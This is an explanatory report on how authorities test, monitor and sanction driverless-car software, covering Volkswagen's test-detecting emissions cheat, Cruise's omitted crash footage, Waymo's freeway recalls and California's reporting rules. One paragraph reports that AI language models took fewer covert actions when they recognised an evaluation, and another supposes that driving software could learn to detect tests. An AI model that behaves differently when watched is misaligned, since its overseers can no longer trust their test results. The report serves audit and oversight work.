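Engineers use regression testing to check that a change hasn't broken something that used to work. They rerun the old tests on the new version and compare the results. In conventional software, they can often trace which functions a change affects. A neural network is harder to check because training it on more pictures of traffic cones alters some of the same numbers it uses to recognise cyclists. Engineers therefore need to repeat the cyclist tests after a fix for cones.

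An update can raise the overall pass rate and still introduce new failures. If the old version passed 9,900 of 10,000 simulated scenarios and the new one passes 9,930, the update may have fixed 80 scenarios and broken 50 others, and some of the 50 may involve children crossing the road. An authority should ask for the list of scenarios that the old version passed and the new one fails. It should also repeat the test that prompted the update, because Waymo's cars have repeated a failure after a software change meant to fix it.

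A careful company also releases new software in stages. It can first run the new version in "shadow mode", in which the software calculates what it would do while the old version drives, and then install the new version on a few cars. Fifty cars driving 150 miles a day would cover 52,500 miles in a week, about the distance California requires in testing before a first permit. Like that testing, a staged release catches frequent faults but not rare ones.

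A long safety record may also describe software that is no longer in use. The study of Waymo's 56.7 million driverless miles ended in January 2025 and covered several software versions, probably none of which is still in service. It is good evidence that Waymo could release safe updates during that period, but weaker evidence about the safety of the version its cars run now.

### Confirming what a car is running

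A version number on a screen proves little, because the car's own software displays it. A hash, which is a short code that a standard formula calculates from a file, is better evidence, because changing a single character in the file changes the code. A manufacturer could register the hash of every release with the authority, and an inspector could compare it with the hash of the software in a car.

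If the software calculates its own hash, an altered version could return the registered hash instead. A separate security chip can prevent this by hashing the software as the car starts and signing the result with a key that the rest of the car can't read. The authority sends a random number for the chip to include in the signed result, so the car can't reuse an old answer. This procedure, called remote attestation, could check a whole fleet in minutes, though the results are reliable only if the chip itself is secure.

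Inspectors can also copy the memory of a few cars in the depot. If 30 cars in a fleet of 3,000 were running an unregistered version, they would need to check about 285 cars at random for a 95 percent chance of finding at least one of the 30.

The hash has to cover the neural network, the maps and the settings as well as the program. A company could leave the program untouched and shorten the car's following distance by editing one line in a settings file. The log of each trip should also record this hash, so that an investigator knows which version was running. California's rule on data recorders does not mention the software version.

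Many vehicles also run only software that carries the manufacturer's digital signature. This protects against hackers and unofficial modifications, but not against a dishonest manufacturer, which can sign any software.

### How Volkswagen's cars recognised a test

American regulators measured exhaust in a laboratory, where a car's driven wheels turned on rollers while a driver followed a published schedule of speeds. Such a test is easy to recognise because the wheels turn for the equivalent of several miles without anyone moving the steering wheel. According to the Environmental Protection Agency's notice of violation of September 2015, Volkswagen's software used the steering position, speed, air pressure and engine running time to detect when the car was being tested.

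Researchers who later analysed the code found stored curves of distance against time that matched known test schedules. While a trip followed one of these curves, the car kept its emission controls fully on. On other trips it cut them back and emitted up to 40 times the permitted amount of nitrogen oxides.

Engineers at West Virginia University exposed the problem without looking for a cheat. The International Council on Clean Transportation, a research group, had hired them to measure diesel emissions on American roads. They fitted portable instruments to three cars and drove one of them, a Volkswagen Passat, from Los Angeles to Seattle and back. They reported in 2014 that the Passat emitted 5 to 20 times the limit on the road and a Volkswagen Jetta 15 to 35 times, though both had met the limit in the laboratory. The third car, a BMW, mostly stayed within the limit on the road, so neither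 the instruments nor diesel engines in general could explain the Volkswagens' results.

The comparison revealed a difference but not its cause. Volkswagen blamed technical faults and in December 2014 began recalling nearly 500,000 cars for a software update. California's Air Resources Board tested updated cars and still found high emissions. It then ran one part of the laboratory test repeatedly, and the emissions kept rising even though the exhaust system was hot enough to clean them. Volkswagen admitted the deception in September 2015. About 11 million cars worldwide had the software used for it.

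Volkswagen also used a software update to improve the cheat. When it pleaded guilty in 2017, the company admitted that its engineers had added the steering-angle check to cars already on the road so that they would recognise tests more reliably. It had told regulators and customers that the update would improve the cars. Checking the software version in every car would not have exposed the cheat, because the cars were running Volkswagen's official software.

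### Cheating and overfitting

Software can do better in a test than on the road even when the company is honest. One cause is overfitting, which occurs when engineers adjust a system to particular cases until it handles them better than new cases of the same kind. A company that tries every version on the same 40 streets will fix whatever goes wrong there. In 2024, former Tesla employees told Business Insider that the company gave extra attention to footage from drives by Elon Musk and well-known video makers. If so, its driver-assistance system may have driven better on their routes, and their videos would have given too favourable an impression of how it drove elsewhere.

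The authority can measure overfitting to published scenarios fairly easily by drawing new scenarios from the same ranges and comparing the pass rates. If a car passes 98 percent of 500 published scenarios but only 90 percent of 200 new ones, chance alone would produce such a gap less than once in 1,000 comparisons.

That result would show that the published score was too high, but not that anyone cheated. To look for a deliberate switch, the authority should change something that reveals a test but should make no difference to the task. For Volkswagen, an inspector could have turned the steering wheel while the car was on the rollers, because the exhaust needs the same cleaning whichever way the front wheels point. For an ADS, engineers could replay the same camera images in a simulator and change only the recorded location, from a test track to an ordinary street. If the car brakes later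 with the street location, the manufacturer would need to explain why. The reason could be innocent, such as a difference in the map, so proving intent would still require the code or the company's internal documents.

AI language models show that a system can also learn to treat tests differently without being programmed to. In September 2025, OpenAI and Apollo Research, which evaluates AI systems, reported that the rate at which a model's written reasoning mentioned that it was being evaluated rose from 2 to 20.6 percent during an experimental OpenAI training run. They also found that models took fewer covert actions when they recognised an evaluation. Test questions can also end up in the training data, a problem known as contamination. In February 2026, OpenAI's audit of SWE-bench Verified, a set of programming problems, found that leading models had seen some of the problems in training,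 which means their scores partly reflected memory.

There is no public evidence that any ADS recognises official tests and drives differently in them. This is only mildly reassuring, because few authorities have made the comparison, and Volkswagen sold cars that detected emissions tests in the United States for about six years before anyone noticed. An ADS could recognise a test from a foam pedestrian, an empty track or the coordinates of a proving ground. If engineers trained it repeatedly on track data, it could learn to respond especially well to foam pedestrians without anyone intending this. Most driving software produces no written reasoning that researchers could search for mentions of the test, so they would have to detect any difference from how the car drives.

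### Tests that a manufacturer can't rehearse

An authority can publish the types of scenario and the range of each variable but keep the exact values secret. Manufacturers then know what their cars must handle but can't tune the software to one particular test. Varying the test can also reveal failures that a fixed test would miss. When the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety, an American research group, put reflective strips like those on road workers' clothing on its pedestrian dummy, the automatic brakes of a Honda and a Mazda often failed to respond.

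The test values don't stay secret for long, because the car's cameras film the test. The authority should therefore draw new values for every run and publish the old ones, which engineers can use for practice. It should also limit and record the number of attempts, because a poor system with a 20 percent chance of passing by luck has an 89 percent chance of passing at least once in ten tries.

The authority should choose the test car from the working fleet, without warning, and check its software hash before and after the test. A manufacturer that supplies its own car can give it clean sensors, a fresh calibration and an engineer's full attention.

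Inspectors can also order rides like any other passenger, but they will need accounts that the company can't trace to the government. The New York Times reported in 2017 that Uber had used a program called Greyball to identify officials who were trying to catch its drivers operating illegally. The clues included phones near government offices and credit cards linked to police credit unions. Uber's app then showed these officials cars that didn't exist. Greyball involved human drivers, but a robotaxi company has the same kind of information about its passengers and could send an inspector along an easier route.

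Because a few dozen rides will rarely include anything dangerous, inspectors should choose destinations that take them past that day's lane closures.

Comparing how a car behaves in tests with how it behaves on the road caught Volkswagen, and it works without knowing how a car might detect that it is being tested. Suppose a car leaves cyclists 1.5 metres of space on the test track, but roadside cameras measure 1.1 metres in ordinary service. The streets may be narrower than the track, so the authority should compare passes at similar speeds and lane widths. If the difference remains, it should judge the car by the figure from the road, whatever the cause.

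### Proving compliance without revealing the data

Manufacturers often object that an audit would expose trade secrets. A zero-knowledge proof, a cryptographic method, lets a company prove a statement about its data without disclosing the data. The authority writes its rule as a set of equations. The company's computer then produces a short proof that the company has private values satisfying those equations, and anyone with the right key can check the proof. A false statement has a negligible chance of passing.

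*Hermes' Seal* (Hasan, Vassilev and colleagues, 2026) tries this for a car approaching a stop sign. Its rule requires enough distance to react and brake, which is 25.6 metres at 30 miles per hour with a one-second reaction time. It also proposes that a regulator issue a set of challenge images. The car would prove that it had detected enough of the objects in them, including every safety-critical one, without revealing its detections. *Show Me You Comply... Without Showing Me Anything* (Scaramuzza, Ferreira and colleagues, 2025) instead presents a way to prove that a particular registered model produced a given output, but does not test it on driving.

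| What the company proves | Time to produce the proof | What remains unproved |
|---|---|---|
| The distance to a stop sign satisfies the rule | 0.008 seconds | That the distance came from the car's real sensors |
| Detections in five challenge images meet the pass mark | 0.09 seconds | That the car's software made the detections |
| A registered image-recognition model produced a given output | About 7.8 seconds | That the cars on the road use that model |

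The first two proofs are fast because they check only the software's output, not the neural network that produced it. A dishonest company could therefore pass the challenge-image test without running the network, by copying the correct answers from the public values that go into the proof and submitting them as its car's detections. Hasan and colleagues acknowledge that a car could supply favourable inputs, and suggest secure hardware to show that the model really ran.

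The stop-sign proof is also flawed because its equations, as outlined, give the result "safe" if the car is far enough away *or* if its software did not confidently detect the sign. A car about to run a stop sign it hadn't noticed could therefore produce a valid proof of safety. The proof may also unintentionally reveal the car's speed, because it publishes the required stopping distance, and anyone who knows the assumed reaction time and road friction can calculate the speed from that.

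Proving that a whole network ran correctly takes far more computing time. For a very simple statistical model, Scaramuzza and colleagues needed about 0.6 seconds to prove a calculation that normally takes five millionths of a second. The 7.8 seconds in the table is the time needed to prove one result from MobileNet-v2, a small image-recognition network. At that speed, one computer could prove the results for 5,000 challenge images in about 11 hours, which is acceptable for an occasional audit. Keeping up with a single camera that takes ten images a second would require 78 computers, and the networks in a robotaxi are much larger than MobileNet-v2.

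Secure hardware slows the calculation much less. In the cited studies, the calculation took between 1.05 and 2.13 times as long, although the authority then has to trust the chip's maker. Hardware could also help with what Scaramuzza and colleagues call the "deployment integrity gap". Their proof covers only a registered set of files, so a company could register one model and put another in its cars. Remote attestation would have to show that the model in the car is the registered one.

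Scaramuzza and colleagues cite Volkswagen as an example of why better audits are necessary, but neither the proof nor the attestation would have exposed the deception. The same software ran in the laboratory and on the road, and the exhaust was clean in the laboratory, so a cryptographic proof of the laboratory result would have been valid.

These proofs are most useful when whoever is checking has no right to see the data, such as a foreign authority, a city or a member of the public. The California DMV has less need of them because it can demand the information and bind its outside experts to secrecy. It would learn more by taking a car from the fleet and testing it on scenarios the manufacturer has never seen.

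## What do authorities learn once the vehicles are in service?

Once a car carries passengers, an authority learns about its driving mainly from the company that runs it. The car records part of each trip, the company keeps the recording, and officials see what the company reports or what they know to ask for.

### What the car records

The California DMV's *Order to Adopt*, the final text of its deployment rules, requires a data recorder separate from any other recorder required by law. The device must capture sensor data for every function that the automated driving system (ADS) controls, beginning at least 30 seconds before a collision. The data must be read-only and stay in the car until someone downloads them with outside equipment. The manufacturer must preserve them for three years after the collision.

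United Nations rules split the recording between two devices. An event data recorder, which the EU has required in all new cars since July 2024, stores data from the few seconds around a crash. A data storage system for automated driving records what the ADS and the user did over several months.

| Recorder | What makes it record | What it keeps |
|---|---|---|
| California's data recorder | A collision in autonomous mode | Sensor data from at least the last 30 seconds before the impact |
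| UN event data recorder (Regulation No. 160) | A crash that changes the car's speed sharply or fires an airbag | Speed, braking and similar readings from the last 5 seconds, and the change in speed during the impact |
| UN data storage system (Regulation No. 157) | The ADS switches on or off, requests a takeover, starts an emergency manoeuvre or detects a collision | The type and time of each event, and the software version |
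| EU rules for driverless vehicles (Regulation 2022/1426) | Similar events, and messages between the ADS and a remote operator | The type and time of each event |

If a robotaxi hits a cyclist, California's recorder should help show whether the sensors picked up the cyclist ten seconds earlier. An event data recorder would show only how fast the car was going and when it braked, and a bicycle may be too light to trigger it. The UN data storage system would show whether the ADS was driving, which is often the main question at Level 3, where a person may have taken over just before the crash. None of these devices would have had to save data on the illegal U-turn in San Bruno, because there was no collision and the ADS kept driving.

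California's wording also leaves gaps in what must be recorded about a crash. The recorder has to save data only if the car crashes while in autonomous mode. In October 2021, a test car from the developer Pony.ai hit a centre divider and a traffic sign in California. The California State Assembly reports that small rounding errors had made the ADS shut down less than 2.5 seconds before the crash. A manufacturer could argue that its recorder didn't have to save the data from such a crash. The rule also doesn't cover the time after the impact, although a car that has just hit someone can still move.

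### What the company must report

NHTSA has required crash reports since 2021 under its Standing General Order. Under the June 2025 version, a company has five days to report a crash in which someone dies or goes to hospital, the car hits a pedestrian or cyclist, or an airbag deploys. It reports less serious crashes monthly if the damage probably exceeds $1,000. The order applies if the ADS was on at any time in the 30 seconds before the crash, so it covers crashes like Pony.ai's.

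California requires manufacturers to send the DMV the same crash reports they send NHTSA, in full and on the same timetable. The DMV should therefore see even the crash descriptions that a company withholds from NHTSA's public data as confidential. The manufacturer must also give the DMV a redacted version, which the public may be able to obtain under the state's public records law. If NHTSA rescinds its order, the June 2025 requirements will still apply in California.

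The other reports are California's own.

| Report | Cars in testing | Cars in commercial service | What it leaves out |
|---|---|---|---|
| Collisions | NHTSA's timetable | NHTSA's timetable | Violations and near misses without a crash |
| Hard braking | Monthly | Not required | Dangers for which the car never braked |
| System failures | Required | Quarterly | Bad decisions by software that is working as designed |
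| Immobilised vehicles | Monthly, if driverless | Quarterly | Stops that the car ends by itself |
| Miles driven in autonomous mode | Monthly | Quarterly | What the car encountered in those miles |

The monthly reports in the table became compulsory in late August 2026, 120 days after the rules took effect. The first quarterly reports cover July to September.

Authorities need the mileage reports to interpret the crash counts. Land Line's *California to Waymo* (2026) reported that Waymo cars were involved in 536 of the 572 autonomous vehicle crashes (94 percent) in California in 2026, as of November 19. But Waymo runs by far the largest fleet, so the figure doesn't show that its cars are worse than anyone else's. The counts also include crashes that the robotaxi could hardly have prevented. Of the 186 Waymo crashes in Los Angeles County in the first nine months of 2026, 82 happened while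 the Waymo was stopped, according to the Los Angeles Times' *L.A. now has more driverless cars, involved in more crashes* (2026).

Reports on immobilised vehicles are more detailed. The manufacturer must give the car's latitude and longitude to four decimal places, which is accurate to about 11 metres, and say how long the car stood there before a person drove it away. It must also report whether the car blocked an emergency vehicle or a fire station, stopped on railway tracks, or stood within 50 metres of another of the manufacturer's stranded cars. This information would reveal clusters of stranded cars that individual complaints might not.

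But these reports omit any car that eventually drives off by itself. They would probably leave out most of Waymo's 1,593 stops in the San Francisco blackout, since the California State Assembly says the cars ultimately completed their trips and returned to their depots. The DMV could close this gap by also requiring a count of stops in a traffic lane that last longer than, say, five minutes without an obvious cause such as a queue.

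Quarterly reports also arrive too late to stop a dangerous fault. If a car stalls on railway tracks on July 2, the DMV may not read about it until the end of September. In urgent cases, the DMV can send the manufacturer a Preliminary Information Notice, based on a credible report from the police or the public or a video on social media. It can then demand footage, coordinates, the software version and a list of every incident of the same type, which can reveal incidents that nobody filmed.

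### What was wrong with counting disengagements

Until the 2026 rules, California's best-known measure of driverless technology was the disengagement. A company had to report each time its ADS switched off because of a failure, or a test driver had to take over for safety. The California DMV's *Autonomous Vehicle Permit Holders in California Logged More Than 9 Million Test* (2026) gives the last annual figures before the change, for December 2024 to November 2025.

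Journalists often used these reports to rank companies, although the DMV had not designed them for that. In 2019 the Chinese company Baidu reported one disengagement for every 18,050 miles and Waymo one for every 13,219, but Baidu had only six disengagements in 108,300 miles, too few to show that its rate was lower than Waymo's. Baidu's true rate could plausibly have been anywhere from one per 8,300 miles to one per 49,000. Baidu may also have tested on easier roads.

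The measure also discouraged caution, because a company looked worse when its test drivers took over at the first sign of trouble than when they waited to see what the car would do. The company also had to judge whether safety had required each takeover, so two companies could count the same event differently.

Disengagement reports became less relevant as the industry moved from testing to service. They covered only vehicles with testing permits, so they left out Waymo's commercial trips. Even in testing, nearly half of the 9 million miles in the last annual figures were driven with no test driver on board to take over.

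Hard braking is a better measure because a car's log can show whether the braking crossed the numerical threshold. The manufacturer must also report what the ADS identified as the reason for braking, and one of the permitted answers is "no recognized object". Many such answers would suggest that the car brakes for things that aren't there. NHTSA investigated Cruise after complaints that its cars braked inappropriately and other drivers ran into them, and closed the case in August 2024 after a software recall. The DMV would find it harder to spot this pattern in a commercial fleet, which doesn't have to report hard braking. The DMV should extend the reporting requirement to commercial service, where most of the passengers are.

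The change also made some takeovers less certain to be reported. Suppose a test driver takes over because the car is about to run a red light, and no component has failed. The old rules clearly counted this as a disengagement, but under the new ones the company reports a takeover only if the driver was responding to a "system failure", which the rules define as a malfunction. A manufacturer could argue that software which misjudges a traffic light has not malfunctioned. If there was no hard braking or crash, the event might not appear in any report.

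### The notice of AV noncompliance

The notice that California police can now issue in place of a traffic ticket goes through five steps:

1. An officer sees an apparent violation of the Vehicle Code or a local traffic ordinance and confirms that the ADS was engaged.
2. The officer writes down the alleged violation, the date, time and place, and the licence plate. If the driving seemed to put anyone at risk of injury, the officer can mark the notice for priority review.
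3. After a traffic stop, the officer leaves the notice with the car's registration and insurance papers, or hands it to an employee who comes to the scene. If there was no stop, the officer must send copies to the manufacturer and the DMV within 72 hours.
4. The manufacturer must file the notice with the DMV within 72 hours of receiving it, or 24 hours for a priority review.
5. The DMV reviews the incident. It can demand sensor data, video and the commands that the ADS gave, and it decides what the manufacturer has to correct.

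The notice carries no fine, though many press reports misleadingly call it a ticket, including KTVU's *Autonomous vehicles will start getting traffic tickets on California streets* and Jacobs's *California just gave police a way to ticket Waymo and other robotaxis*. Neither the regulation nor the California DMV's instructions to manufacturers, *Notice of Autonomous Vehicle Noncompliance Reporting Requirements* (2026), mentions a fine, and the California State Assembly confirms that the notice has no specified penalty. The DMV can restrict, suspend or revoke a permit if a manufacturer files a notice late or doesn't correct the problem.

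Bryant Walker Smith, a law professor at the University of South Carolina, called the notice an "indirect mechanism" in Popular Science's *What happens when driverless cars break the law?*. Matthew Raifman, who studies autonomous vehicles at the University of California, Berkeley, compared it with the notices regulators send to power plants that exceed their pollution permits. The comparison fits because a regulator wants the plant or the software fixed, and a small fine would matter little to either company.

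A notice also differs from a ticket because no court tests the allegation. A human driver can contest a ticket before a judge, but the regulation on notices provides no separate way to contest one. The number of notices therefore shows how many violations officers believed they saw. The DMV should check each notice against the car's data before treating it as a proven violation.

After a traffic stop, the DMV depends on the manufacturer to forward the notice. The California State Assembly criticised this arrangement but overlooked the rule that police must send the DMV a copy when there was no stop. The 72-hour deadline is also uncertain because it runs from "receipt", and an empty car may drive for hours with the notice in its glove compartment. This concern is realistic, since *Waymo Tailgates, Tries to Pass CHP Blockade In SF While Another Drives* (Maxwell, November 2026) reported that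 a Waymo had been driving around San Francisco with a parking ticket on its windshield. Having officers send every notice to the DMV electronically would solve both problems.

There appears to be no public count of the notices that police have issued since July 1, 2026. The DMV could easily produce one, since manufacturers file the notices electronically. If it published each company's count and miles driven, the public could see whether violations were becoming rarer, though a low count might mean only that few officers used the form.

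Some states let police cite the company directly. Texas has treated the owner of the ADS as the operator for purposes of traffic law since 2017, and an order by Arizona's governor allowed police to cite the company from 2018. But officers do not always cite the company when they can. In June 2024, police in Phoenix stopped a Waymo that had driven into oncoming lanes and let it go without a citation because, according to the dispatch record, the officer could not issue one to a computer. California's notice carries no fine, but it does give officers a form suited to a vehicle with no driver.

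### What Cruise left out

All of these reports depend on the company telling the truth, even when it could lose its permit as a result. On October 2, 2023, a Cruise car in San Francisco hit a woman, stopped, and then dragged her. Cruise had to choose whether to disclose the dragging, which was the most damaging fact for the company.

Cruise's car had recorded the dragging on video, and more than 100 employees knew about it before the company met regulators the next day. In public, Cruise emphasised that a human driver had hit the woman first and that its own car had braked hard. The company showed journalists a clip that ended before the dragging, and its first written report to NHTSA also left the dragging out.

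Accounts differ on what Cruise showed the DMV. The DMV said that the video it saw on October 3 ended when the car first stopped. It learned about the dragging from another government agency, asked for the full footage and received it on October 13. Cruise's law firm, Quinn Emanuel, concluded that employees had meant to play the whole video and that a poor internet connection had probably prevented officials from seeing it clearly. But nobody from Cruise mentioned the dragging to the DMV, because the employees had decided to rely on the video to show it.

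The DMV suspended Cruise's driverless permits on October 24, partly because the company had misrepresented safety information. The financial penalties came later:

| Authority | Date | Penalty | Reason |
|---|---|---|---|
| California Public Utilities Commission | June 2024 | $112,500 | Withholding information about the crash |
| NHTSA | September 2024 | $1.5 million | Crash reports that omitted the dragging |
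| US Department of Justice | November 2024 | $500,000 | A false report intended to influence a federal investigation |

These add up to about $2.1 million, a small sum for a company on which General Motors had spent billions. Losing the permits harmed Cruise far more, as it never regained permission to operate without a human driver in California, and General Motors later closed the robotaxi business.

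Cruise had the footage, so a better recorder would not have prevented any of this. The DMV needed a way to get all of the footage quickly. It can now demand video as part of a collision report, but the examples in the rule again focus on the 30 seconds before the impact. Cruise's worst mistake came after the impact, so the DMV should routinely ask for the recording until the car has made its final stop and everyone is clear of it. It should also download the recording instead of watching it in a video call.

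### The school buses

In September 2025, a bystander in Atlanta filmed a Waymo driving around a school bus that had stopped with its red lights flashing. NHTSA opened an investigation the following month after seeing media coverage. In Austin, Texas, the school district already had cameras on its buses to catch drivers who pass them illegally. By November 20, those cameras had recorded 19 violations by Waymo cars since the start of the school year. In one, a child who had just crossed in front of the car was still in the road.

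The cars didn't hit anything and nobody was hurt, so Waymo had no crash to report to NHTSA. California's new reports would probably have missed the violations too, because the cars didn't get stuck, and a car that fails to stop for a bus doesn't brake hard.

Waymo told the district that it had updated its software, but the district found from camera footage that five of the violations had happened in November, after the company said it had made changes. The district asked Waymo to stop operating near schools while children were getting on and off buses, and Waymo declined. In December, Waymo recalled about 3,000 vehicles, according to CBS News' *California DMV blocks Waymo robotaxis from freeways after construction zone incidents*.

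The district could count violations but not the times a Waymo stopped correctly. Only Waymo had data on all its encounters with stopped buses, so NHTSA needed information from both to calculate a failure rate. But an authority shouldn't wait for that rate before acting when the cars keep making a mistake that could kill a child.

### What each source misses

No source records everything that a fleet does wrong, but each misses different things.

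| Source | What it shows best | What it undercounts |
|---|---|---|
| Company reports | Crashes, with exact times and places | Violations that cause no crash, and anything the car failed to detect |
| Cameras outside the car | What the car did, whatever its own log says | Events on quiet streets, and what happened before and after the clip |
| Police | Violations that a trained witness saw | Violations with no officer nearby, or when the officer is too busy to write a notice |
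| Riders | Frightening or very long trips | Mistakes on empty trips, and those that a rider doesn't notice |
| City agencies | Blocked streets and repeated problems in one place | Anything that nobody called about |

Riders can report things that cameras outside the vehicle would not explain. CBS News interviewed a man whose Waymo drove through a construction zone in May 2026, with police in pursuit. He said the car sped up. An official could confirm the speed from a log, but might never have looked for it without his complaint. However, riders are poor judges of permit limits because few know what the permit allows.

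City records cover a longer period than a few videos, but they are an imperfect measure of how driverless cars behave. San Francisco gave Waymo cars 589 parking tickets in 2024, 4,178 in 2025 and another 4,131 by July 19, 2026, according to Gazetteer SF's *Waymo has been slapped with more than 8,300 parking tickets* (2026). The increase doesn't prove that the cars park worse, because the fleet also grew and more patrols would produce more tickets. San Francisco's transport officials warned in 2023 that 911 calls probably captured only a fraction of the cars that blocked traffic, because most of the reported stops happened late at night, when few people were around to notice.

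People share the most dramatic failures many times on social media, which can make them look more common than they are. Popular Science describes a CNN analysis that combined federal records with social media footage and found hundreds of driverless cars running red lights, entering oncoming traffic or making other dangerous moves. This is good evidence that the failures happen, but it can't show how often they happen per mile. Video from outside the car also may not show whether the automated driving system was engaged, so an investigator still needs the car's log.

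An authority can use two incomplete sources to estimate the total number of incidents, including those missing from both. Suppose a company reports 60 stranded cars in a city during one quarter. The fire department lists 40, and 30 of those also appear in the company's report. The company therefore reported 75 percent of the stranded cars the fire department knew about. If it reported the same share of all stranded cars, the true total was 60 ÷ 0.75, or 80, and the company left out 20.

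Biologists use this method to count fish by catching, marking and releasing some of them. Here it works only if the two lists are independent. If both tend to include cars on main roads and miss those on side streets, the true total will be higher than 80. Even if the estimate is too low, the DMV could ask the company about the ten cars that appear only on the fire department's list. Some may not meet the legal definition of an immobilised vehicle, and the company should be able to show why.

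To match the lists, the DMV needs the time and place of each event. California requires both for robotaxis but exempts manufacturers from reporting them for privately owned cars in non-commercial use, presumably to protect the owners' privacy. If many Californians come to own driverless cars like the Cybercab, the DMV will know how many of those cars got stuck but won't be able to check that number against a fire department's log. The DMV could ask for the date and postcode instead, which would protect privacy and still allow a rough comparison.

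## What happens when a condition is broken?

A regulator's response should be proportionate to the breach. Taking a whole fleet off the road because of one late report would be excessive, but a letter is not enough when cars keep driving into roadwork zones. The California DMV has several measures between those extremes, and NHTSA has others.

| Measure | Who uses it | Effect |
|---|---|---|
| Request for information | California DMV | The manufacturer must hand over details of incidents, such as video, coordinates and software versions |
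| Operational restriction | California DMV | The permit covers fewer cars, areas, road types, hours or weather conditions, or the cars need a person on board |
| Suspension | California DMV | The affected cars must stop driving themselves until the DMV is satisfied |
| Revocation | California DMV | The manufacturer loses the permit |
| Recall | The manufacturer, or NHTSA by order | The manufacturer must fix a safety defect in every affected car in the country |
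| Civil penalty | NHTSA | The company pays up to $27,874 per violation, and up to about $139 million for a related series |

### How California can restrict a permit

The California DMV normally has to give a manufacturer 30 days' written notice before it restricts, suspends or revokes a deployment permit. The grounds in section 228.24 include inadequate insurance, misleading information in a report, an unanswered request for information and an unreasonable risk to the public. Another ground is failure to comply with any provision of the deployment rules, so in principle a company could lose its permit for filing a mileage report a day late. The rules don't match sanctions to breaches. A published scale of sanctions would be more credible, because companies are unlikely to believe that the DMV would revoke a permit over a late report.

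The DMV can act without notice if a manufacturer misrepresents the safety of its ADS, deploys functions that it didn't disclose, or has an open federal recall of the ADS. It can also act at once against an "imminent hazard".

A manufacturer that receives 30 days' notice can have a hearing before the order takes effect if it asks within ten days. If the DMV hasn't reached a decision by the effective date, it must postpone the order. After an immediate order, the manufacturer has five days to request a hearing, and the DMV must hold it within 21 days of the request. The request does not pause the order, so the cars stay off the road in the meantime. The company loses a few weeks of business if the DMV is wrong, but someone could get hurt in those weeks if a justified order had to wait.

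The hearing is not very independent, because the DMV's director either conducts it or appoints a DMV employee to do so. Section 228.22 allows an immediate restriction on a deployment permit if the manufacturer's "testing" poses an imminent hazard. The word "testing" looks like a drafting mistake, and a company in commercial service could object that it isn't testing. Section 228.24 covers hazards from deployment, so the DMV can rely on that instead.

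The DMV must lift a restriction, a suspension, or even a revocation once it is satisfied that the manufacturer has dealt with the problem.

### Waymo's cars in construction zones

Waymo began carrying passengers on freeways in the San Francisco Bay Area, Los Angeles and Phoenix in November 2025. According to Waymo's account in NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026), one of its cars in Phoenix drove past signs closing a freeway ramp and into a construction zone on April 11, 2026. This happened five more times on April 19. The next day the company's Field Safety Committee began to review the events, and it restricted freeway driving until Waymo had improved how its cars got information about closures and responded to them.

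On May 18, seven Waymo cars in the Bay Area drove between the cones into freeway lanes under construction. The ADS had failed to recognise the construction zone, had given too much priority to avoiding some other hazard, or both. The committee restricted freeway driving again on May 19. Waymo's Safety Board asked for more information on June 1 and decided on a recall on June 8.

The recall covered all 3,871 vehicles with Waymo's fifth-generation ADS that could drive on freeways without a driver. The new software was better at recognising construction zones, gave them priority over other freeway hazards, and slowed the car when it might be in one. Waymo also made more use of information about planned closures and let remote assistants do more for a car that had entered one.

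Waymo started installing the software on June 16 and returning cars to freeways on June 25. All its driverless cars had the software by June 29. Engadget's *Waymo is pausing all freeway rides* dates the return to July, perhaps because the service came back gradually.

On November 5, three Waymo cars entered an active construction closure on US Route 101 near Burlingame. The next day, another tried to pass California Highway Patrol vehicles on Interstate 280 during a traffic break, in which patrol cars hold back all the traffic behind them. An officer had to swerve in front of the car to slow it, according to Potter in *Waymo Is Banned From California Freeways After A Series Of Incidents*.

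### The order of November 11

On November 11, the DMV barred Waymo's driverless cars from every freeway in California. The restriction applies to Waymo's deployment and driverless testing permits, according to *DMV Grounds Waymo Robotaxis on California Freeways, Including LA* (2026). Waymo therefore appears free to test on those freeways with a driver at the wheel.

Waymo stopped its freeway rides in Phoenix, Miami and Austin the same day, although the DMV has no authority there. The public learned of the order six days later. In *Waymo suspends all driverless taxi rides on freeways after ban in California*, Kelety (2026) quoted DMV spokesman Jonathan Groveman, who blamed "recurring incursions" into construction zones "where construction workers, vehicles and equipment are present". Kelety also reported Waymo's reply that the encounters on Route 101 had caused no injuries or collisions. Waymo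 called the episodes "largely isolated incidents", as Potter reported, and said it had paused freeway rides elsewhere to evaluate its performance.

Waymo's recall filing makes it hard to accept that the incidents were "isolated". According to AutoSpies' *Waymo Recalls Its ENTIRE Robotaxi Fleet*, the filing lists eight closed-lane incidents between October 1 and November 6 and three more on November 9. Waymo reported no collision in any of them, but 11 entries are too few to rule out a crash rate of nearly one in four. If entries had continued at the same pace, Waymo's fleet would have had about six more in the 21 days that the DMV may take to hold a hearing. Some of the 11 may have happened outside California, and cars that made the same mistake in the same place are not independent cases. Even so, the DMV had good reason to act without waiting for a car to hit a road worker.

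If Waymo received the order on November 11, it had until November 16 to request a hearing. There is no public sign that it requested one.

Giving the DMV's explanation, Groveman told reporters that the November incidents followed "prior restrictions and corrective actions", but did not say who had imposed those restrictions, according to KQED's *‘Hazard to Public Safety’*. The order might settle this, but there appears to be no public copy. Waymo said in June that it had "voluntarily restricted freeway operations", according to Curry's *Waymo Pulls Nearly 4,000 Robotaxis From Freeways After Recall* (2026). Its report to NHTSA also describes the decision as one made by its own committee. The driving conditions in Waymo's August *Statement and Map of Operational Design Domain* (2026) had not changed since March 2025, apart from the areas covered. This is consistent with either a voluntary pause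 or a DMV restriction that had already ended.

If the DMV ordered the earlier restriction, it presumably also agreed to lift it, and its review missed a problem. If Waymo restricted itself, the company may have decided alone that its June software was good enough to return to freeways. The DMV could make clear which happened, and help other authorities, by publishing its orders and its reasons for lifting them.

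The freeway restriction appears to remain in force in December 2026. Waymo was still working on the remedy when it filed a new recall for closed freeway lanes on November 19, according to The Straits Times' *Waymo recalls self-driving cars over closed freeway lanes, manual traffic control*.

### What a recall can achieve

For a robotaxi, a software recall usually means an over-the-air update. A manufacturer that finds a safety defect must report it to NHTSA within five working days and fix it free of charge, although Waymo called its November filings "voluntary" in Engadget's *Waymo recalls robotaxis after they drove into closed freeway lanes*. The manufacturer does have considerable control over when it concludes that a problem is a defect.

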